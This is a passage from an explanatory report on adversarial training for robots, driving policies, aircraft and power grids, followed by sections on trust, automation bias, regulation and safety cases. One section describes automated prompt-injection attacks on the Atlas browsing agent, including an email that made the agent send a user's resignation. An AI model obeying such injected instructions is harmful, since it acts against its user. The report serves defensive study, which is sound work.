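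The robot also fell under the Miki policy. No single kind of disturbance within the limits made it fall, but any two together did. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees and harmful commands, the real robot lost its balance on flat ground, as the simulation had predicted, and an automatic stop engaged before it hit the floor. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it stayed up in both simulation and reality. This agreement is strong evidence that the weakness was in the policy, not the simulator.

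### Mixing the adversary with random disturbances

The Miki policy had already been trained with domain randomization, including random noise and pushes. To make it more robust, Shi and colleagues continued this training but replaced the random disturbances with the learned adversary 5% of the time. They kept this percentage low because an adversary that topples the robot too often makes the policy overcautious.

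They then trained new adversaries against the hardened policy. These failed to make the robot fall, in simulation or on the real machine, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. In the real tests, an operator also pushed the robot. The hardened robot kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and on a mattress, where the original had fallen. It also crossed sand, slippery ditches and stony mountain roads. Hardening barely affected how accurately the robot followed speed commands, changing the average error by less than 0.01 metres per second on all four kinds of terrain tested.

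A failed attack doesn't prove that every attack would fail. In another experiment in the same paper, the random pushes used in training came only from roughly the front or back, and the first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. Once hardened against this attack, the policy withstood pushes to the left, but a second adversary succeeded by pushing to the right. A third round might have revealed another weakness. The adversaries also didn't alter the robot's height scan, whose 208 measurements of the ground ahead make up most of the Miki policy's input. The trials on difficult ground were demonstrations and don't provide a failure rate.

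The same method toppled a simulated robot with a conventional controller, which plans the robot's steps from equations of motion. So a legged robot can have this kind of weakness even without a neural network.

### Dangerous traffic made to order

Recorded traffic contains very few near-crashes, so driving policies trained on it see few dangerous situations. Developers could write dangerous scenes in advance, but a policy may overfit to them. *Closed-loop adversarial training* keeps generating new scenes that are dangerous for the current policy. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 500 real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo.

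Each episode starts from a recorded scene with one other vehicle marked as the opponent. The method, also called CAT, then works as follows:

1. A traffic model trained on real driving proposes many paths the opponent might take and gives the probability of each.
2. The program looks up the paths that the policy's car took on its latest attempts at this scene.
3. It checks each of the opponent's paths against each of the car's paths for a collision.
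4. It picks the opponent's path with the highest score and replays it while the policy drives and learns.

The score of opponent path i is

$$P_i \sum_j P_j\, \alpha^{k_{ij}}$$

where P_i is the traffic model's probability for that path, P_j is the weight of the car's recorded path j, and k_ij is the time step at which the two collide. Pairs that don't collide add nothing. The factor α, at most 1, gives less weight to later collisions, because the traffic model's predictions become less certain with time.

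Suppose α is 0.9 and the car has two recorded paths with a weight of 0.5 each. A gentle cut-in has a probability of 0.25 and hits one path at step 10, so it scores 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.044. A violent swerve has a probability of 0.05 and hits both paths at step 5, so it scores 0.05 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.030. Like adaptive stress testing, CAT favors likely failures over dramatic ones, so it picks the cut-in.

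Zhang and colleagues use the car's own recent paths because a model of human drivers would poorly predict how a half-trained policy drives. CAT therefore also needs no access to the policy's network. CAT's main simplification is that the opponent follows a fixed path during the episode. If the policy brakes early, the other car stays on its path, whereas a real driver might react.

### Scenes the policy can learn from

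A generator that looks for collisions can produce scenes in which every action ends in a crash. Like other unavoidable failures, these scenes are useless for training, and they may make the policy too timid. Some generators also produce impossible behaviour. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes vehicles that spin on the spot or make turns no car could make. The paper's own generator can be adjusted from realistic to aggressive, and training gradually increases both its aggressiveness and the frequency of attacks.

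Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, published in June 2026, deal with the problem in two steps. Their method, *AlignADV*, first teaches CAT's traffic model to avoid hopeless scenes. A rule-based driver that knows where every other vehicle will go attempts each generated scene. The scene counts as solvable if this driver avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. The traffic model G then trains on pairs of opponent paths from the same scene, usually one solvable (τ_w) and one not (τ_l), to reduce the loss

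$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{G(\tau_w)}{G_{ref}(\tau_w)} - \beta \log \frac{G(\tau_l)}{G_{ref}(\tau_l)}\right)$$

Here G_ref is the original model, σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.05. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the new model makes the solvable path twice as likely as before and the hopeless one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.659.

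This training cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, out of about 15,400. The scenes remained dangerous, since the average time to collision at the closest moment stayed at 0.58 seconds.

The second step is choosing which scenes to train on. A separate network predicts the probability p that the current policy will succeed in a scene, based on what the policy does in 149 fixed situations and how it would act at key moments of the scene. AlignADV then draws scenes in proportion to 1 − p, so a scene with a predicted success rate of 30% comes up seven times as often as one with 90%. The predictions are right 73% of the time overall, and about 89% for the tenth of cases with the lowest predicted success rates.

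Mei and colleagues tested the policies on recorded and adversarial versions of 98 scenes that they had kept out of policy training.

| Training scenes | Crashes, recorded | Route completed, recorded | Crashes, adversarial | Route completed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Solvable scenes, drawn at random | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
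| AlignADV | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

AlignADV also took 41% fewer training steps than CAT to bring the crash rate on recorded scenes below 16%. The four methods rank in the same order in every column, which makes the overall trend fairly convincing. The individual gaps are less certain, because CAT and AlignADV differ by about four crashes in 98 scenes, and in the adversarial scenes the gain from choosing scenes by ability is smaller than the spread between training runs.

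"Solvable" means solvable by a driver who can see the future. A scene in which a car suddenly emerges from behind a lorry could therefore pass the test even though no real driver would have time to react. The rule-based driver also follows its lane and relies mostly on braking, so the test may reject scenes that a better driver could escape by swerving.

None of the policies is close to usable. The best one crashed in about one in eight recorded scenes, each only nine seconds long.

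### A small aircraft with uncertain aerodynamics

Designers never know exactly what aerodynamic forces will act on an aircraft. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (October 2025) treated this uncertainty as the adversary in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*. They simulated a 4.9-kilogram model aeroplane with a wingspan of about 2 metres. The policy controls the throttle and the three sets of control surfaces to fly a path like a figure of eight, with climbing and descending turns, in winds of 3 to 7 metres per second plus gusts.

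Six coefficients in the simulator determine the aerodynamic forces and moments on the aircraft. The adversary can change all six at every step. Marquis and colleagues used flight data to set limits on how much and how fast the coefficients can change. Training alternates between the policy and the adversary, as in RARL.

The comparison policies were trained with random shifts under the same limits. Each combination of method and training length produced four policies, and each policy flew 1,000 test flights. The test adversary had trained against a separate, conventional controller, so it didn't favour either group.

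| Training | Rounds | Average distance from path | Largest distance, averaged over flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts | 100 | 4.8 m | 8.5 m |
| Random shifts | 500 | 4.9 m | 8.8 m |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.8 m | 10.9 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.2 m | 6.5 m |

Adversarial training gave the best results after 500 rounds and the worst after 100, probably because the short runs ended before the policy had learned to cope with an opponent that was also improving. Stopping early could therefore make the method look harmful. The benefit is clearest in the worst flights. Policies from the longer adversarial runs rarely strayed more than 15 metres from the path, while the others occasionally strayed by as much as 25.

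Training for 500 rounds takes about 91 hours of simulated flight for the policy and another 91 for the adversary. The policies trained on random shifts had only half as much simulation in total, but more would probably not have closed the gap, since they were no more accurate after 500 rounds than after 100.

Marquis and colleagues also trained one policy against an adversary for 1,000 rounds and compared it with the conventional controller. Under adversarial shifts, the policy's average distance from the path was 2.8 metres, compared with 6.0 metres for the controller. Under random shifts, the averages were 2.3 and 5.0 metres. This comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the adversary, because it includes no policy trained on random shifts for the same length of time. The researchers warn that the results depend on their design and tuning, and they leave flight tests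 to future work.

### A browsing agent in routine use

Language-model agents face a related threat called prompt injection, in which a web page or an email contains instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company trained the agent in its Atlas browser against such attacks. The attacker is another language model, trained by reinforcement learning. It can test a draft attack on a simulated copy of the agent, read how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the draft before committing to it. In one attack it found, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks that still succeeded and released it to all Atlas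 users. This is a rare case of adversarial training in routine operation, but OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The company also thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What the adversary changes | Basis for its limits | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid contest | One line, once a day | Lines that undergo maintenance | Simulation |
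| Learned grid opponent | One line, every four hours | Researchers' choice of lines | Simulation |
| ANYmal robot | Orientation estimate, commands, forces on the feet | Measured sensor error and field experience | Simulation and hardware |
| CAT and AlignADV | Path of one other vehicle | Model of recorded traffic | Simulation |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Six aerodynamic coefficients | Flight data | Simulation |
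| Atlas browser | Text that the agent reads | Whatever an attacker could write | Routine use |

The most credible disturbance models are based on measurements. If a robot falls when its orientation estimate is off by 3 degrees, and errors that large occur on ordinary floors, the developer has good reason to worry. Limits on how fast a disturbance can change also matter, because they rule out the rapid switching that adversaries tend to discover. The disturbance models in the grid studies are less credible because their limits mainly keep the task manageable. Their adversaries also disconnect only one line at a time, while a storm can bring down several.

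Knowing the measured range of a disturbance still doesn't show how often the harmful sequence occurs. Sensor errors of 3 degrees do happen, but the adversary's attack works only if they arrive in the right order and coincide with an unlucky command. Of these methods, only CAT and AlignADV weight each disturbance by its estimated probability, and that estimate comes from a model of ordinary traffic whose training data include few crashes.

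Adversarial training didn't reduce normal performance in the grid, robot or driving studies, unlike in many of the benchmark tests. One likely reason is that the standard policies were still failing in normal conditions. A policy that can't keep the grid running on an ordinary day, or that crashes in recorded traffic, can learn from almost any difficult case. Adversarial training may start to reduce normal performance once policies are good enough that only rare attacks defeat them.

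Before routine use, the grid, driving and aircraft policies would need tests outside the simulators they were trained in. These tests could start with the robot study's method, which was to run the same attack in simulation and on the robot and check that the policy fails at the same attack strength in both. The robot study was also the only one of the four to report testing the finished policy against newly trained adversaries. That test needs no hardware, and the other three studies could add it with little extra work.

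## Whether robustness justifies trust

After Shi and colleagues hardened the policy of their four-legged robot, no new adversary they trained could make it fall. A developer with a result like that may want to argue that people can trust the policy in high-stakes use. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Serious failures come from conditions that training missed or from attackers.
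2. Adversarial training reduces those failures.
3. Tests can show the reduction.
4. Demonstrated reliability warrants reliance.
5. Operators and the public will adjust their reliance to match it.

The last premise is about *trust*, meaning what people feel towards a system or how far they rely on it, while the others are about *trustworthiness*, meaning how much reliance the system merits. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People can over-rely on a poor system or leave a good one unused, and making a policy more robust does not by itself correct either mistake.

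Robustness is only part of trustworthiness. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) divides trustworthiness into five dimensions: robustness and reliability, safety, transparency, accountability, and privacy and security.

### Where serious failures come from

There is good evidence that attacks and unfamiliar conditions can cause serious failures. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, describes how a small change to a camera image could make a car misread a stop sign. Shi and colleagues used realistic disturbances to unbalance a robot that had rarely failed in the field.

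A policy can cause harm by doing exactly what its reward encourages. In the drawer-opening test by Chen and colleagues, one policy performed almost perfectly but always overstrained the robot's joints. An adversary that tries to lower the return would not have found this fault, because the return did not include strain.

A developer can respond by penalizing strain or by rewarding the adversary for causing safety violations, as Shi and colleagues did with falls. Either way, someone has to think of the hazard first, so the premise holds for a large class of serious failures but not all of them.

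### What training removes

Hardening greatly delayed blackouts in the grid experiments by Pan and colleagues, which supports the second premise. The main objection is that protection may not extend beyond the disturbances used in training. Changes in brightness caused some hardened Atari policies to fail, and new adversaries kept beating KataGo after each defence.

However, the premise only requires fewer failures, and developers can train for the conditions they expect. This reply is convincing for natural conditions if the developer has measured them well, but it is much weaker for attacks. Suppose a policy has ten weaknesses, each equally likely to cause a failure by chance, and training removes nine. Chance failures fall by 90%, but an attacker who finds the tenth weakness can exploit it every time.

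### What tests can show

A certificate or a long run without failures can be strong evidence, but only for the disturbances or conditions it covers.

For rare failures, the run may have to be impractically long. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. By then the developer would probably have retrained the policy many times, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

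Simulation and adaptive stress testing can find failures much sooner, but developers still need some tests on the real machine to check the simulator and the disturbance model.

Surviving 1,000 attacks does not mean that a policy has less than a 1% chance of failing against the next one, because the attacks a developer tries are not a random sample of those the policy will face. The developer can instead report how much computation the strongest failed attack used, what access it had and how large a disturbance it could make. This shows how much effort the policy has withstood, though a new kind of attack may still succeed with less effort.

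### Robustness and resilience on a power grid

What a test shows also depends on whether it measures robustness or resilience. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) distinguish the two in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*. A *robust* policy loses little performance when disturbed, while a *resilient* one quickly recovers whatever it loses.

They tested one ready-made policy on a small simulated grid with 14 connection points. Each of the 35 episodes could last up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks. The disturbances changed the measurements that the policy received and left the grid itself alone. There were three sources:

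- Random errors set a reading to zero or multiplied it by a random factor. Each error lasted 30 minutes on average.
- A gradient attack changed readings by up to 10% at every step, to make the policy's preferred action look less attractive.
- A learned attacker chose when to interfere. It could replace readings with zero or a very large number, or change them by up to 10% to provoke a particular action.

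The robustness metrics include the reward lost, the time until the grid fails, the reward per action and the number of changed actions. Another metric scores how similar a changed action is to the original, from 0 to 1. If both actions make two changes at the same substation, with one change in common and the others unrelated, the score is 0.75.

To measure resilience, Tjhay and colleagues record the time from the start of a disturbance to the lowest point of performance, and from there to the highest point that follows. They also measure the area between the reward curves with and without the disturbance, which reflects both the size and duration of a loss. The same timing method applies to the state of the grid, compared at each step with its state in an undisturbed run.

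| Disturbance | Survival time, as a share of normal | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions | Steps for the grid state to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors (20% chance of a new one per step) | About 95% | 6.1 | 0.005 | 331 |
| Gradient attack | Over 90% | 1.7 | 0.240 | 452 |
| Learned attacker | Under 30% | 53.4 | 0.025 | 1,057 |

The learned attacker changed about 5% of actions but cut survival time by more than 70%. The timing of its changes probably explains some of the drop, but it could also make much larger changes than the gradient attack, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of learning.

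One episode under the learned attacker shows why the two properties need separate metrics. The grid took about 20 steps (an hour and 40 minutes) to recover from a large departure from its undisturbed state, but about 200 steps (nearly 17 hours) to recover from a smaller one later. A test that recorded only the size of each departure would have ranked the second as less serious.

The recovery metrics can mislead on their own. Measured by reward, the policy's performance dropped less often under the learned attacker (0.38 times per 1,000 steps) than under the other disturbances, even though the grid failed soonest under that attacker. A blackout ends the episode, so later drops aren't counted. "Recovery" also means reaching the best level after the low point, even if that level is below normal.

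Tjhay and colleagues did not compare a hardened policy with a standard one. They also did not set the scores a policy would need for certification, but propose setting them with the people who make decisions about the grid.

### From reliability to reliance

People rely on lifts, bridges and autopilots because of their test results and service records, and it would be odd to demand more of a neural network with an equally good record. But how much reliability is enough depends on the role.

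Suppose a grid policy makes one dangerous decision in 10,000. If it makes a decision every five minutes, a dangerous one occurs about every 35 days. Few operators would accept this from a policy that acts alone. If the policy only makes recommendations, and a dispatcher catches nine out of ten dangerous ones, one gets through about once a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm it would cause and on how often dispatchers make equally serious mistakes without the policy.

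The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades reliance in a similar way. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The evidence for a policy might be sufficient for Level 1 but not for Level 3.

### How people adjust their reliance

The dispatcher in this example catches nine out of ten errors, no matter how rarely they occur. Experiments on automation give reason to doubt that people would stay that watchful when errors are rare.

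Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers carry out several flight tasks at once while an automated system handled one of them. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing when it failed. A hardened policy that behaves steadily for months could have the same effect on its operators.

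In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it didn't flag, and some followed its wrong advice even though other instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

People can also rely too little on an automated aid. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, found that people who saw an aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

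Relying too much on a better policy can cancel its benefit. Suppose hardening halves the grid policy's rate of dangerous decisions, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If the dispatcher becomes less vigilant and catches half of them instead of nine in ten, the rate that gets through rises from 1 in 100,000 decisions to 1 in 40,000.

Operators could practise on simulated failures, and the display could warn them when conditions go beyond those the developer tested. These measures are sensible, but the results of Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that explaining the policy's weaknesses isn't enough. The developer needs to measure whether operators rely on the policy less in situations where it is less reliable.

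The grid, robot, driving and aircraft studies of adversarial training measured blackouts, falls, crashes and distances from a path. They did not test whether people trusted a hardened policy more than a standard one, or whether any extra trust was deserved. The power-grid test by Tjhay and colleagues involved no people, although in the intended use a dispatcher decides whether to accept each recommendation. The fifth premise therefore has the least direct support.

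The public may also care about things that robustness doesn't address. In an EASA survey on the ethics of AI in aviation, 66.7% of respondents rejected at least one of the proposed uses, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Their concerns included accountability and data protection as well as safety and the limits of AI performance.

### What the law and official guidance require

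*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It deals with natural conditions and attacks separately:

- Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.
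- Systems must resist attempts by unauthorized people to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and to tampering with training data.

Adversarial training could help with both duties, but the article doesn't require it, and it doesn't set a minimum worst-case return or an attack budget. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to state its robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

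Technical standards should fill in the details, and a system that meets them will count as complying with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

The missing standards are one reason that lawmakers postponed the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two new dates:

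- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components of the electricity supply.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, as listed in Annex I.

Even after the second date, Article 15 will not apply directly to every robot, car and aircraft. Cars and aircraft were already under their own sectors' rules, and the 2026 regulation moved machinery under its own as well. The European Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, and future aviation rules for AI safety components must take the Act's requirements "into account".

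The 2026 regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. The system's intended purpose, as its provider defines it, must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A grid policy sold to prevent dangerous overloads would probably qualify, but one sold only to cut costs might not, even if both could cause the same blackout. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

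The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which organizes risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework lists "secure and resilient" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and treats robustness as part of being "valid and reliable". Organizations using the framework decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

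NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and the stage at which the attack occurs. An FGSM attack on a trained policy counts as *evasion*, and tampering with training data counts as *poisoning*. The main defences it lists against evasion are adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which it says improve robustness but reduce accuracy and require more computation. It covers only attacks, so developers still have to handle other sources of failure, such as glare, ice and worn motors.

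European aviation guidance has only recently begun to cover reinforcement learning. EASA's second concept paper on AI, from 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) proposed a third version that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, and took comments on it until 12 August 2026. The paper is technical guidance and not yet a route to certification.

EASA is also drafting formal specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that reinforcement learning is to follow later. In September 2026, the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

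### Combining safeguards in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building such arguments to reinforcement learning. Developers revise the argument as they learn more about the system. The paper's example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding with anything.

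A safety case for an adversarially trained policy would start from hazards such as hitting a pedestrian or overloading a power line. The developer would then explain what keeps each hazard unlikely and give the evidence. Robustness tests would support one part of the argument, and other safeguards would cover failures that training does not prevent.

| Safeguard | What it covers that training does not | How it can fail |
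|---|---|---|
| Action filter | Unsafe actions from any cause, including a badly chosen reward | Its sensor data are false, or no safe action is left |
| Monitoring | Conditions outside the tested range | The data look normal, or the warning comes too late |
| Human takeover | Situations that the developer did not foresee | The person is slow, inattentive or absent |

An *action filter* checks each action before the machine carries it out, and the check doesn't depend on why the policy chose that action. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 18.75 metres to stop. A pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead, and an altered image makes the policy keep the car at the same speed. In a tenth of a second the gap would shrink to 18.5 metres, which is less than the car needs to stop, so the filter brakes now.

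On a power grid, a filter could simulate each proposed switching operation and reject any that would overload a line. Simulating one proposed action takes far less computation than simulating every possible breakdown hours ahead. The filter can still approve a harmful action if an attacker has falsified the measurements it uses.

*Monitoring* means checking for signs that the developer's assumptions no longer hold. Al-Refai and colleagues describe the usual approach, in which the developer defines the conditions the system is meant for, and a monitor detects when the system leaves them and triggers a safe fallback. A car might slow down and pull over when its camera and radar disagree, for example because of false frames like SHIFT's.

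*Human takeover* works best when the operator has time to think. A grid dispatcher who receives a recommendation every five minutes may be able to check it, but a legged robot can fall within a second or two, leaving an operator almost no time to step in. At EASA's Level 3, there may be nobody present to take over, so the other safeguards have to work without human help. Given the experiments on over-reliance, the safety case must include evidence of how often people notice a failure, even where someone is available to take over.

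The safeguards add the most protection when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a policy chooses a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours and the filter misses 1% of such actions. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 hours. But suppose 10% of the dangerous actions come from false sensor readings that also mislead the filter. The filter then misses that 10% plus 1% of the rest, or 10.9% in all, and a dangerous action gets through about once in 9,200 hours.

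Improving the filter's rules would do little about this, because even a filter that was perfect with correct data would let one through every 10,000 hours. Giving the filter its own sensor could help far more. Hardening the policy against that false reading would also help, if the correct action can still be inferred from the policy's other inputs.
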